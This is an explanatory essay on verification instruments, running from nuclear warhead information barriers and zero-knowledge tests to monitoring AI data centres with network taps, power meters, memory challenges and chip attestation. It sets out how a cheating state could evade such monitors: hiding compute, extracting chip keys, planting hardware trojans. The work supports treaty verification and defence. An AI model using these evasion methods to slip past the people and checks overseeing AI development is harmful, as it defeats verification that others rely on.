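Host equipment is probably the better choice where the inspectors' own would be dangerous to use or impossible to take home. A camera built for explosive atmospheres may be the only kind anyone can use near solvent vapour, and a probe that has been in nerve agent may never be clean enough to fly back to The Hague.

Size is a weaker reason to use the host's equipment than it seems, since the IAEA has its own portable system for weighing uranium cylinders. But some machines are part of the building, such as the cranes that lift spent nuclear fuel into disposal canisters. In *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards*, Finch, Hamel and colleagues (2019) suggest using data from these cranes. They chose this case partly because the weights and movements are unlikely to be sensitive.

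The hardest case is when a host lends an instrument because the full measurement would reveal too much, since the host may then also refuse to let inspectors examine the instrument closely or compare its result with a second one. The same difficulty arises if an AI developer offers to repeat a computation on its own chips. Inspectors can accept a higher risk of a false reading if it would have to agree with several other records than if a single result from the host's machine would settle the matter.

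The IAEA's methods recover some of the lost assurance, but they make borrowing less convenient for the host. If a sealed scale breaks, the operator may have to wait for an inspector before anyone can open it.

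## Instruments for nuclear warheads that two rivals had to trust

A fuel factory can let inspectors copy a uranium cylinder's weight from the factory's own scale because the weight is not very secret. Nuclear warheads are harder to inspect, because checking whether an object is a real warhead requires measuring the radiation it emits or absorbs, and a full measurement would reveal the warhead's design. Inspectors need an instrument that both sides trust, which takes the measurement but reports only whether the object is a real warhead. Researchers have worked on such instruments since the late 1980s. But according to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026), no state has yet tried to confirm the dismantling of another's warheads under an arms control agreement.

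The United States and Russia avoided the problem by focusing on missiles and bombers. New START, their last such treaty, expired in February 2026. It covered only deployed strategic weapons, so a warhead stopped counting once its owner took it off a missile. MIT News' *A novel approach to a longstanding challenge in nuclear arms control* points out that the other side could not tell whether the owner then destroyed, stored or sold it. If a future treaty limited the warheads themselves, a cheat could hand over a convincing dummy for destruction and keep the real weapon.

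### Host certification and inspector authentication

Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* distinguishes host certification from inspector authentication. In host certification, the host satisfies itself that an instrument is safe to use in its facilities and will reveal nothing beyond the agreed result. In inspector authentication, the inspectors satisfy themselves that the instrument reports true and complete data and that nobody has altered it to fake compliance. Both involve checking that the instrument does everything the parties agreed on and nothing else. The CWC's "authentication documents" provide much less, since they show only that the OPCW's Secretariat approved an item.

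Suppose inspectors bring a radiation detector to a weapons plant, and the host's engineers want to spend a week in their own laboratory checking it for a hidden transmitter or memory. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) calls this kind of access "a prime opportunity for tampering", especially if no inspector is present. The engineers could install a switch that makes the detector accept a dummy warhead as real. The inspectors would therefore want a week alone with the detector after its return, but they could add a transmitter during that week, so the host would want to check it again.

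Under Brotz's rule, an instrument in such cases counts as supplied by the last party that had sole control of it. If the host buys an ordinary laptop and keeps it until the inspection, the inspectors have to treat it as the host's equipment.

The same difficulty arises after the measurement, when the inspectors would like to take the detector home to confirm that it worked properly, but its memory may contain a bomb design. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, write that a viable system has to satisfy a host protecting classified items and also give inspectors high confidence in the outcome, which could require access to the equipment afterwards. They conclude that no system has ever done both.

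Brotz suggests spreading the checks over the instrument's whole development. The parties would first agree on a complete list of permitted functions. They would then compare the circuit diagram with the list, the circuit board's layout with the diagram, and the finished board with the layout. For software, they would compare the source code with the list and the compiled program with the source code. Once they trusted a compiled program, they could compare later copies with it bit by bit or by hash, which leaves little doubt.

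The earlier comparisons are less certain because someone must work out everything a design can do. Brotz notes that many of the tools for this do not exist yet. To test a new tool, one team could hide changes in a design and another could use the tool to search for them without knowing what or where they are.

### Information barriers

Most projects have tried to build an information barrier, which is hardware and software that takes the secret measurement and displays only an agreed result, such as a green or red light. Designers have used two methods to decide which light comes on.

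With the attribute method, the instrument checks a few properties, such as whether the object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium. The parties have to negotiate these thresholds, and *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that the thresholds may themselves be sensitive. For example, a minimum mass that every warhead must meet reveals a lower limit on the plutonium in the smallest one.

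With the template method, the instrument compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspectors already believe to be real. They might take the reference warhead from a randomly chosen deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies. The comparison takes minutes rather than hours and works with a simpler detector. But somebody has to store the reference measurement between inspections, and that measurement is secret too.

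The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002 brought together the United States, Russia and the IAEA, which was to verify material from dismantled weapons. Kütt and Glaser describe a system that US researchers developed for it, which checked six attributes with a gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter. Four computers collected the data, and a fifth combined them and handled user interaction. A later American version needed only one computer for the measurements, but it ran Windows XP, so a Russian inspector would have had to trust millions of lines of American code.

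*Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and Finney, 2012) reproduces an American information barrier design from 2000. It has a "security watchdog" that reacts if somebody opens the case, presumably by erasing the data. An optical fibre or similar link carries results in one direction only, to a very simple display. These parts protect the host well, but they do nothing to assure an inspector that the green light is genuine. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes barriers as helping with host certification but making authentication harder. When a barrier hides more of the measurement, inspectors can see less of how it reached its result.

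In an initiative launched in 2007, Britain and Norway became the first pair of states, one with nuclear weapons and one without, to develop an information barrier together. They built two prototypes. The first detected cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that stood in for weapons material, and the second measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The partners designed the modules themselves from parts anyone can buy, used a small 8-bit processor, and published the circuit diagrams and software.

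When two sides develop an instrument together, both understand the design, so neither has to reconstruct it later. Joint development does not show that a given unit matches the published design, and the processor is still a commercial chip whose maker keeps its layout private. In *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016) expect processors to be the hardest part of treaty equipment to verify because they are likely to be its most complex components.

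### An Apple computer from the 1980s

Kütt and Glaser, working at Princeton, had built an earlier barrier around a modern circuit board with largely open-source software. Because the board's processor was proprietary, they based their prototype on an Apple IIe, a computer too simple to hide much in and too old for anyone to have sabotaged it for this purpose. Its 6502 processor, a chip from the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have reconstructed the chip's whole circuit from detailed photographs, and one project has built a working replica from individual transistors. The prototype's program takes up about 4,000 bytes, so an expert could read all of it.

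The prototype uses the template method. Each gamma ray that hits the detector produces a voltage pulse, whose height depends on the ray's energy. The computer sorts about 262,000 pulses by height, groups them into 12 broad energy bands and compares the count in each band, M, with the count in the template, T:

χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

If the template has 400 counts in a band and the new object produces 440, that band adds 40² / 400 = 4 to the total. When two objects are identical, chance differences add about 1 per band, or roughly 12 altogether. A much larger total means the objects differ. Kütt and Glaser arbitrarily set the limit for their test at 100, and the parties to a treaty would have to negotiate their own.

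They took 150 measurements of a cobalt source and another 150 after adding a weak caesium source nearby. The results for the two arrangements did not overlap, which shows that a very primitive computer can tell them apart, at least with laboratory sources. A real warhead in its container would be a harder test. At the radiation levels they expect in an inspection, each measurement would take two to three minutes.

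The 6502 processor's age is a good but incomplete reason to trust it. Nobody in the 1970s could have planned a back door for an inspection device that did not yet exist, but manufacturers still produce the 6502, so a chip with the right label may be new and altered. Kütt and Glaser suggest examining chips with X-ray microscopes or confirming their age. The prototype also depends on newer parts, including the component that turns pulses into numbers. Kowitt and colleagues add that an old computer still has a program and stored data, which both sides would have to check.

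### Measurements that never contain the secret

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in which the instrument never records the secret, so nobody has to hide it afterwards. They borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique for proving that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues reviewed the proposal for Sandia National Laboratories and set out its steps in *Zero Knowledge Protocol*.

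A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead and strikes a grid of detectors. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they need no electronics. Before the measurement, the host secretly gives each detector a starting number of bubbles, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total.

Suppose that total is 1,000. The beam adds 300 bubbles behind a dense part of the warhead, so the host starts that detector at 700. It adds 800 behind a thinner part, so the host starts the detector there at 200. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a uniform grid with no trace of the weapon's shape. If a dummy lets through enough neutrons to add 450 bubbles where the real warhead would add 300, that detector ends at 1,150. Random variation is about 32 bubbles, the square root of 1,000,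 so an excess of 150 is easy to see.

A cheating host could prepare a separate set of detectors to match the dummy, so the inspectors decide at the last minute which set goes with which object. If one of two objects is a dummy with its own detectors, the host has a 50% chance that the inspectors choose the pairing it needs to pass. Its chance of passing ten such rounds is less than one in a thousand.

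Marleau and colleagues considered this last-minute choice one of the most valuable parts of the proposal. It gives inspectors a real role even when the host owns the instrument and keeps them away from the data, and it would work with other kinds of detector. But they also found several difficulties:

- The test shows only that the objects are the same, and a host could present a row of identical empty containers. One object must be a warhead that the inspectors already accept as real. It has to be available at every inspection, with reliable safeguards against a swap in between.
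- A failed match reveals part of what the host was hiding. If the warhead stands slightly out of line with the detectors, its edges appear in the image. If the neutron beam never comes on, the inspectors see the starting numbers and can work out the whole picture.
- Each measurement might take between tens of minutes and several hours, so inspectors could not repeat it hundreds of times as a computer would.

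An honest host could thus lose its secret through a technical fault. One look at the detectors might reveal the secret, even if the inspectors did not keep the result.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) built the bubble detectors and showed that these can confirm that two objects are identical without revealing their shape or composition. This moved the proposal from calculation to experiment.

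*Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) proposed a physical version of a hash, which scrambles the measurement without electronics or software. The method uses high-energy photons, which different nuclei absorb at different energies, so replacing plutonium with another metal changes the result. MIT News reports that in a simulation with a Soviet warhead design, two 21-second measurements detected a standard set of dummy warheads with a probability above 99.9%. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that a related method works with neutrons.

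In the neutron version, the host places a foil of secret thickness in the beam. Suppose that at one energy the foil lets through half the neutrons and the warhead a third. The detector then registers a sixth of the neutrons, and the inspectors can't tell whether this comes from 1/2 × 1/3 or, say, 2/3 × 1/4. But if they measure the reference warhead and the new object behind the same foil and get a sixth both times, the two objects let through the same share of neutrons at that energy.

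Danagoulian was right to tell MIT News that "you can't hack the laws of nature", but a host could swap the foil. A dummy that let through a quarter of the neutrons would pass the test behind a foil that let through two thirds. Both sides therefore have to watch the foil from the first measurement to the last, because the physics protects the secret only as long as the setup stays the same.

### A barrier made of 500 parts

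Engel and Danagoulian's method still used a digital recorder, which captured far more than the inspectors needed. In 2026, Kowitt and colleagues replaced the recorder with a circuit of about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and single transistors, each about a centimetre in size. The circuit has no software or programmable chip. Anyone can buy the parts, and a suspicious party can X-ray them or cut them open.

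The circuit selects neutrons by arrival time, which depends on their energy. A generator emits a short burst of neutrons, and the faster, more energetic ones reach the detector first. Uranium-235, the kind used in weapons, strongly absorbs neutrons at an energy that corresponds to an arrival time of about 56 millionths of a second after the burst. The circuit counts neutrons that arrive between 54 and 58 millionths of a second and discards all other signals. In a separate run, it counts those that arrive between 95 and 105 millionths, a period with no strong absorption by uranium. The inspectors read the totals from a row of lights and divide one rate by the other. Only 15 of the components carry the detector's full signal, so the host can concentrate on those.

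At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the team used highly enriched uranium to represent a genuine weapon part and depleted uranium to represent a fake. The ratio was 0.372 for the enriched uranium and 0.482 for the depleted uranium. The difference was about six times the combined measurement error, so it is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

However, these were the two extremes of enrichment. Inspectors would need about 100 times as many counts to detect, with the same confidence, a fake whose ratio differed from the genuine one by only a tenth as much. The neutron generator was also unsteady, and the team left the worst day's data out of this result. They have not yet tested the circuit against a fake made of the right material in the wrong shape. Their checks do not cover the detector, cables or power supply, where somebody could also hide something.

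Because the circuit is so simple, somebody has to adjust or rebuild the hardware to count neutrons in a different period, while a digital system would need only a new setting. This is acceptable for a treaty whose inspectors have to answer the same narrow question for decades, but less so if their questions change.

### Taking some units apart to trust the others

Cutting a component open checks it thoroughly but leaves the instrument useless. To solve this, one side supplies several identical units, and the other randomly picks some to dismantle and some to use. The supplier does not know in advance which units will be dismantled, so it risks exposure with every unit it alters.

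Suppose the host supplies 20 detectors, 2 of which it has altered, and the inspectors dismantle 10. The first altered unit has a 10/20 chance of being left intact. If it is, 9 of the other 19 units are also left intact, so the second altered unit has a 9/19 chance. The chance that the inspectors dismantle neither is therefore 10/20 × 9/19 = 45/190, or about 24%. The table shows how this changes with the number of units altered and dismantled.

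| Altered units out of 20 | 10 dismantled | 15 dismantled | 18 dismantled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 | 24% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 4% | 0.1% | 0% |

A host with a 24% chance of escaping detection each time it tried this would have less than a one in a thousand chance of escaping at five inspections in a row. A state that stands to lose a treaty and its reputation might not risk even one attempt.

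A careful cheater would alter only one detector. If the inspectors dismantle 10, the altered one has a 50% chance of being missed, but it helps the cheater only if the inspectors then pick it for the measurement. If they use only one detector, the chance that the altered one is both missed and used is 1 in 20. Inspectors should therefore dismantle many detectors and use few.

Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspectors supply *n* instruments, the host destroys all but two, and the parties use those two interchangeably. They put the risk of an undetected substitution at 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)], or about 0.5% for 20 instruments, which is the probability that the only two altered instruments are the two that survive. That figure makes sense if a single altered instrument would be detected because its readings differed from its partner's. But the host also fears a hidden recorder,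 which need not change the readings, and one recorder is enough to steal a design. A single altered instrument has a 2/*n* chance of surviving, or 10% for 20 instruments. To get this below 1%, the inspectors would have to supply more than 200.

Random selection eases the conflict between certification and authentication because only one side has to take anything apart. If the host builds the detectors, it already knows what is in them, and the inspectors can take a randomly chosen share to their own laboratory and examine it for as long as they like. The detectors kept for use must stay under joint control, because if either side had one to itself overnight, the other could no longer rely on the sample.

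The CWC has no such procedure, and the host's tests at the point of entry must leave every instrument working. The OPCW could still borrow the idea for cheap equipment. For example, an inspection team could bring five identical notebook computers and let the host take three of them apart.

### Why nobody can prove a chip clean

These figures all hold only if dismantling an altered unit exposes the alteration. If the examiners recognise an alteration only half the time, the chance that both altered detectors in the batch of 20 go unnoticed rises from 24% to 56%. If they can never recognise one, the chance is 100%, however many units they dismantle.

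This is a real possibility with modern chips. Kowitt and colleagues write that current techniques cannot rule out undeclared circuits among millions of transistors with features of around 50 nanometres, which are too small for ordinary X-ray images. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip without adding a circuit. They changed only the distribution of the impurities that make its transistors work, so the layout stayed the same and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the difference.

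Testing a chip from the outside has limits too. If a hidden function starts only when the chip receives one particular pattern of 64 bits, a tester trying a million patterns a second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all. Mathematical proofs can show that a program meets its specification, but they usually assume that the chip executes the program correctly.

Digital signatures, which the IAEA uses to protect readings from shared instruments, depend on the same assumption. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) note that an attacker may be able to extract the secret key or alter the hardware, and that a signature does not show whether the sensor itself gave a true reading. They propose a passive sensor that is very hard to copy and whose material makes the data trustworthy without any electronics.

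Cankaya cites "one review" for the claim that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The link appears to lead to the 2016 paper by Kemp and colleagues. If so, the source is a research article that proposes an alternative to electronics, so Kemp and colleagues had a reason to stress their weaknesses.

The statement still fits the record. In 2019, Kütt and Glaser, who were trying to make electronics trustworthy, found that almost thirty years of work had produced no widely accepted system. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, written by specialists in finding weaknesses in security devices, warns that information barriers and seals may give only a feeling of security.

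Checking is still useful, and the quotation does not imply that every device is compromised. Engineers often find vulnerabilities, and a circuit of 500 visible parts has far fewer places to hide one than a modern processor does. But they cannot show a suspicious rival that nothing remains to be found. Cankaya concludes that AI inspections should not depend on a chip that both sides trust, and proposes that each side use its own hardware to check the other's results.

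## Devices for measuring an AI cluster, and why inspecting a chip does not settle trust

A warhead inspector has one narrow question to answer and can do it with a circuit of 500 simple parts. Inspectors at an AI cluster would have several questions about machines that may switch tasks from one minute to the next, and nearly every instrument that could help them contains modern chips. Many of these instruments already exist in some form, but it is much less clear whether two rivals could both trust them. Specialists disagree about whether to build chips that both sides can trust or to manage without them.

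### What inspectors would want to know

Inspectors would first want to know which chips are present. They can count them, compare serial numbers with a register and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that states could start doing this immediately.

The inspectors would also want to know whether the chips are training a model or running a finished one, because an agreement might ban large training runs but let companies keep serving customers. In training, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange large volumes of corrections to the model's weights. Chips running a finished model mostly take in questions and send out text, which involves far less data.

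Finally, they would want to know whether the work the host declares is all the work the cluster did. This is probably the hardest question, because even a small share of undeclared work can be enough for a violation. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers a data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If the host hid 1% of this capacity, it would have 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second for secret work and would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by MIRI, in about 116 days.

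All this concerns clusters that the inspectors know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will target the weakest part of the system, so excellent instruments in one building are of little use if the host has a secret cluster in another. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that the research group Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. To find the rest, states would rely more on sales records, informants and satellites than on instruments inside data centres.

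### Instruments outside the chips

The main instruments differ in how much they see of the host's secrets and in how close they are to being ready.

| Instrument | What it reads | What it sends out | Who has to trust it | Progress by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network tap | Data passing through a cable | Hashes of the data | Inspectors, to hash everything correctly; the host, to leak nothing else | Ordinary taps are in wide use; the version for treaties is a design |
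| Power meters and other analogue sensors | Electricity use, temperature, radio emissions | Measurements, or only an alarm | Inspectors, to measure correctly; the host, to record no finer detail than agreed | Sensors exist; methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Memory challenge | Whether a server holds certain data, and how fast it replies | Hashes of questions and answers | Inspectors, to keep accurate time; the host, to ask only permitted questions | Early experiments |
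| Separate computers that re-run samples | Selected records, including model weights | An agreed verdict | Each side trusts its own computers | Exact re-running works for a small model; the secure room is a design |
| Functions built into the AI chips | The software and data on the chip | A signed report | Both sides, and they must also trust the chip's maker | On sale, with known weaknesses |

Network taps have the longest commercial record. Cankaya notes that the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp the traffic on its trading network. On an AI cluster, a tap is easiest to install on the cable to the outside world, which carries questions in and answers out. A tap between the chips would reveal more about training, but the traffic there is far heavier. Baker and colleagues write that tapping all of it would require changes to advanced networking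 hardware, some of which manufacturers package with the AI chips.

Power meters are simpler, but their readings are harder to interpret. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a site with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, or a kilowatt per chip. Suppose the host's log implies an average of 9 megawatts for a month and the meter shows 9.3. The extra 0.3 megawatts could come from 300 chips doing secret work, hot weather or inefficient software. If inspectors can predict the site's power draw only to within 5% of its capacity, 500 chips could do secret work unnoticed. At the speed in Gloria Z's example, those chips would reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 23 days.

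A cheat could also inflate the estimate by declaring a wasteful program and secretly running an efficient one. Baker and colleagues would check whether declared work seems unnecessarily slow. They still expect measurements from outside to leave significant margins of error, which matters more as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

Power use can also help distinguish training a model from running one. Cankaya describes a demonstration in which an AI model used records of power, temperature, memory use and similar data to classify a cluster's work and estimate the size of the model involved. Scher and Thiergart expect this classification to be difficult when a state is trying to disguise its work. They think it could be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then record what each kind of work looks like on that cluster.

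A host could instead make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a cluster into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group that produces 100,000 words or word fragments a second for customers, at 200 bytes each including packaging, needs to send 20 megabytes a second. At that speed, sending a one-byte correction for each of a trillion weights would take almost 14 hours, and training requires a great many such exchanges. Inspectors could check a limit like this without seeing any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that is safe today may not be in a few years.

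### Questions that a server must answer quickly

A memory challenge can show that a server has no room for a secret model. The inspectors' device fills the server's memory with random data, which can't be compressed, and then checks randomly chosen pieces of it. If the host has kept some of the memory for something else, the data that should be there will be missing.

For example, suppose the host claims to have filled 80 gigabytes but is using 10 of them to store a hidden model. Each question then has a one in eight chance of hitting a missing piece. After 35 questions, the host's chance of escaping detection is (7/8)<sup>35</sup>, or less than 1%.

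The host could keep the missing pieces elsewhere and fetch them when asked, so the device also times the answers. According to Cankaya, a server reads its own working memory in roughly a tenth of a microsecond, while a request to another server takes one or two microseconds and a fast solid-state disk takes several. These differences are large enough to measure if the device is close to the server and the network adds little random delay. As of mid-2026, Cankaya knew of no demonstration in which a device on the network had distinguished one server's memory from another's. The engineering firm Amodo Design had begun experiments on wiping memory in this way.

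The test also interrupts the host's work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours. The test would therefore suit occasional checks better than continuous monitoring. For example, it could be run before a cluster changes from one permitted use to another.

Taps, meters and memory challenges can reveal discrepancies with the host's account, but they cannot show what a particular computation did. To check that, separate computers in an evaluation room would repeat a sample of the recorded work and compare the results.

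### How a chip vouches for itself

AI chips can already report on their own activity. The technique is called attestation, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines as hardware providing cryptographically signed evidence about its identity, configuration and operating state. It works like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique secret key into each chip at the factory. It also issues a certificate, signed with the manufacturer's own key, that identifies the chip as genuine.
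2. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can overwrite calculates a hash of the next program before handing over control. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chip adds each hash to a protected record.
3. The inspectors' computer sends the chip a random number, so that the host cannot answer with an old report.
4. The chip returns the record of hashes together with the random number and signs both, using its secret key or another key that the secret key has certified.
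5. The inspectors check the signature and follow the certificates back to the manufacturer. They then compare the hashes with those of the software that the two sides agreed on.

Attestation usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area in which a program can run without the computer's owner seeing its data. The chip encrypts everything the program stores in memory outside the chip and blocks other software from reading it. Cloud companies sell this as "confidential computing", mainly to customers who do not want the company to see their data.

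The same feature could address both fears in an inspection. The host would load its model into the protected area, and the inspectors would load their test questions. Attestation would show both sides that only the agreed program was running there, and only the test result would come out. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

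Chips could also help show where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip replies to servers in known places, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from within 150 km. But the only evidence of which chip replied is a signature made with the chip's key. Anyone who extracted that key could leave a computer with it in the declared building and move the chip to another country.

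### What a valid report leaves open

A valid report shows that a particular program started on a particular chip, provided that the chip has not been compromised. The inspectors still have to establish what the program does. If they have only a hash, they also need evidence that it corresponds to the source code they reviewed, which is difficult to get if the developer keeps part of the code secret.

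The hashes may also leave something out. Gloria Z describes an audit of a private AI service for WhatsApp, in which the security firm Trail of Bits emphasised that incomplete measurement creates vulnerabilities. For example, if the hashes do not cover a setting that can turn off the logging of computations, the host can change that setting and still produce a perfect report. Somebody could also alter the software after it has started.

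Even a complete report covers only one protected area. A machine can run several, each unable to see the others, so the host could provide a report of permitted work in one area while running an unapproved model in another. Attestation would therefore have to cover everything on every chip, or inspectors would need taps and meters to find unreported work.

The deeper problem is that anyone who controls the manufacturer's key could certify a key for a chip that does not exist and then sign whatever reports they liked. The inspectors' computer would accept these reports because the signatures and certificates would all be genuine. The inspectors would be in a similar position to a host that checks the Secretariat's labels on an instrument, except that the chip's maker might be a company controlled by one of the two rivals. A Chinese inspector who checked Nvidia chips in Texas would be relying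 on an American company, and an American inspector would have the same problem with Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. Gloria Z considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the technology to accept.

Even honest manufacturers have struggled to protect these functions. Bellemare wrote in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) that current trusted execution environments are not secure against physical attacks. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that researchers had found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions in a single year, and expected the current and next generations of AI chips to be insecure too. In June 2026 Gloria Z wrote that documented attacks could break the privacy of commercial AI services that rely on these environments. A state with the chips in its own building would probably find it even easier to extract their keys.

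That is partly because the designers mainly wanted to stop a cloud company's administrators from using software to read a customer's data. They relied on locked cages and cameras to keep out anyone who might tamper with the hardware. In an inspection, the suspect owns the cages and cameras, and may have a government laboratory capable of such tampering.

Gloria Z points out that a long list of vulnerabilities does not prove the approach is hopeless, since all complex systems have bugs and secret designs slow researchers down. Manufacturers can also improve their security, and Baker and colleagues cite the iPhone as an example. Hobbyists often broke its protections in the early and mid-2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

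But manufacturers can usually repair only the software. If the chip itself is flawed, the owner may have to replace it. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Why nobody can clear a chip on arrival

If inspectors cannot rely on the data a chip reports about itself, they might examine the chip directly. The officials who check chemical inspectors' equipment have a few hours, which could be enough for some electrical tests. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) describes such tests as fast and cheap, but says they offer negligible assurance against a sophisticated change that leaves the chip's normal behaviour intact. Methods that provide strong evidence, such as X-ray tomography or removing the chip's layers one at a time, are too slow and expensive to use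 on every chip.

Taking the best images usually destroys the chip, so examiners can study only a sample, and they may miss tampering even in the chips they image. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, studied electron microscope images of four chips, made with successively finer manufacturing processes. Designers assemble chips from a library of small standard circuits. In each chip's library, the researchers found pairs of circuits that do different things but look the same in the images, and the problem was worst in the finest process. To show that this matters, they designed a back door that such images would not reveal in a small open-source processor.

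The finest process in the study was 28 nanometres, which is old by the standards of AI chips. Dorschel and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the design of the libraries, so sharper microscopes might not solve it. They also offer a fairly easy remedy, which is for designers to identify the confusable pairs in advance and avoid them. Their improved detection method found every altered circuit in an earlier set of test chips.

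This remedy assumes that the designer is honest and that someone else makes the change later, for instance by altering the design file on its way to the factory. Between rival states, the designer may be the suspect. Dorschel and colleagues also exclude attackers who alter the manufacturing process. Such attackers could change the impurities in a few transistors almost invisibly, as in the experiment Cankaya cites.

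*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the checks available from a chip's design to its manufacture and concludes that no single technique gives enough protection. According to Cankaya and colleagues, the threats in the survey include malicious circuits in components that a designer buys from another firm, altered impurities, and a different piece of silicon substituted inside the chip's package. A software update cannot repair any of these.

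*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, places the risk of such hidden changes mostly in the early stages of design and manufacturing. By the time a chip reaches an airport, the opportunity to catch them has largely passed.

Thorough verification would have to begin years earlier. Baker and colleagues outline a programme in which the designer would disclose the circuit and specialists would look for weaknesses in it. Observers would watch the factory, and examiners would take apart a random sample of finished chips to compare them with the design. Ilhan and colleagues recommend combining several checks and concentrating them on the chips where an attack would do most harm. They also suggest neutral authorities that could examine manufacturers' data without publishing trade secrets. Such verification might work well for a simple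 chip that two states commission together, but it would be much harder for an AI processor with billions of transistors, whose maker has strong commercial reasons to keep the design secret.

The inspectors' own instruments raise the same problem for the host, because taps and digital meters contain chips too. But an instrument can be small and slow, and its owner can choose the supplier. A state may have good reason to trust a chip that its own engineers designed and made, even if it cannot prove to its rival that the chip is clean. Cankaya notes that Germany's air surveillance network uses security devices built around chips from a protected supply chain.

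### Whether to build chips that rivals can trust

Cankaya draws the most sceptical conclusion and recommends that researchers "strongly de-prioritize" AI chips and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. The argument rests partly on the record of nuclear arms control and partly on time, since governments may want an agreement soon and the chips it would cover are already in data centres. Cankaya therefore wants equipment that technicians can add to existing clusters within weeks or months, for less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. Each side's processors would check the other's, so both sides would have to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as the glass splitters that copy light from one optical fibre into two.

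This makes trust depend on the security of the building rather than on the chip. Guards, cameras and sensors would have to ensure that no cable bypasses the taps and that no radio signal carries significant amounts of data out. Nobody has tested the complete system. Cankaya presents it as a working draft and asks specialists to find its mistakes.

Supporters of hardware-enabled guarantees want verification built into the equipment itself. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) proposes extending attestation from individual chips to a whole data centre, and combining it with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters. A developer could then prove, for example, that it was running a certain model with the required safeguards, without revealing the weights. Aarne acknowledges that this needs research and precise technical standards,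 because today's products are a patchwork.

Building verification into the chip makes it more accurate, because a function inside the chip has direct access to the code and data, while a power meter gives only indirect evidence. It also relies on technology that companies have a commercial motive to improve, with or without a treaty. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use trusted execution environments to assure customers of their privacy. Gloria Z adds that several projects publish open designs for security chips, some of which are already in commercial products. An open design gives examiners something to compare the chip with, though it does not prove that the factory followed the design.

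Built-in functions could also enforce rules. In the "flexible" version developed by James Petrie, Aarne and others, a secure processor next to the AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Such a chip would remain under control even if the host moved it to a secret site. But whoever controlled the secure processor might also be able to shut down a rival's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

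The two camps are closer than they first appear. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test one version of the secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues class the more recent proposals with network taps because they also work from outside the AI chip. A separate processor removes the need to trust the AI chip's maker. The camps still disagree about whether two rivals could ever examine that processor thoroughly enough to trust it, and on present evidence Cankaya's doubts seem justified for anything complex.

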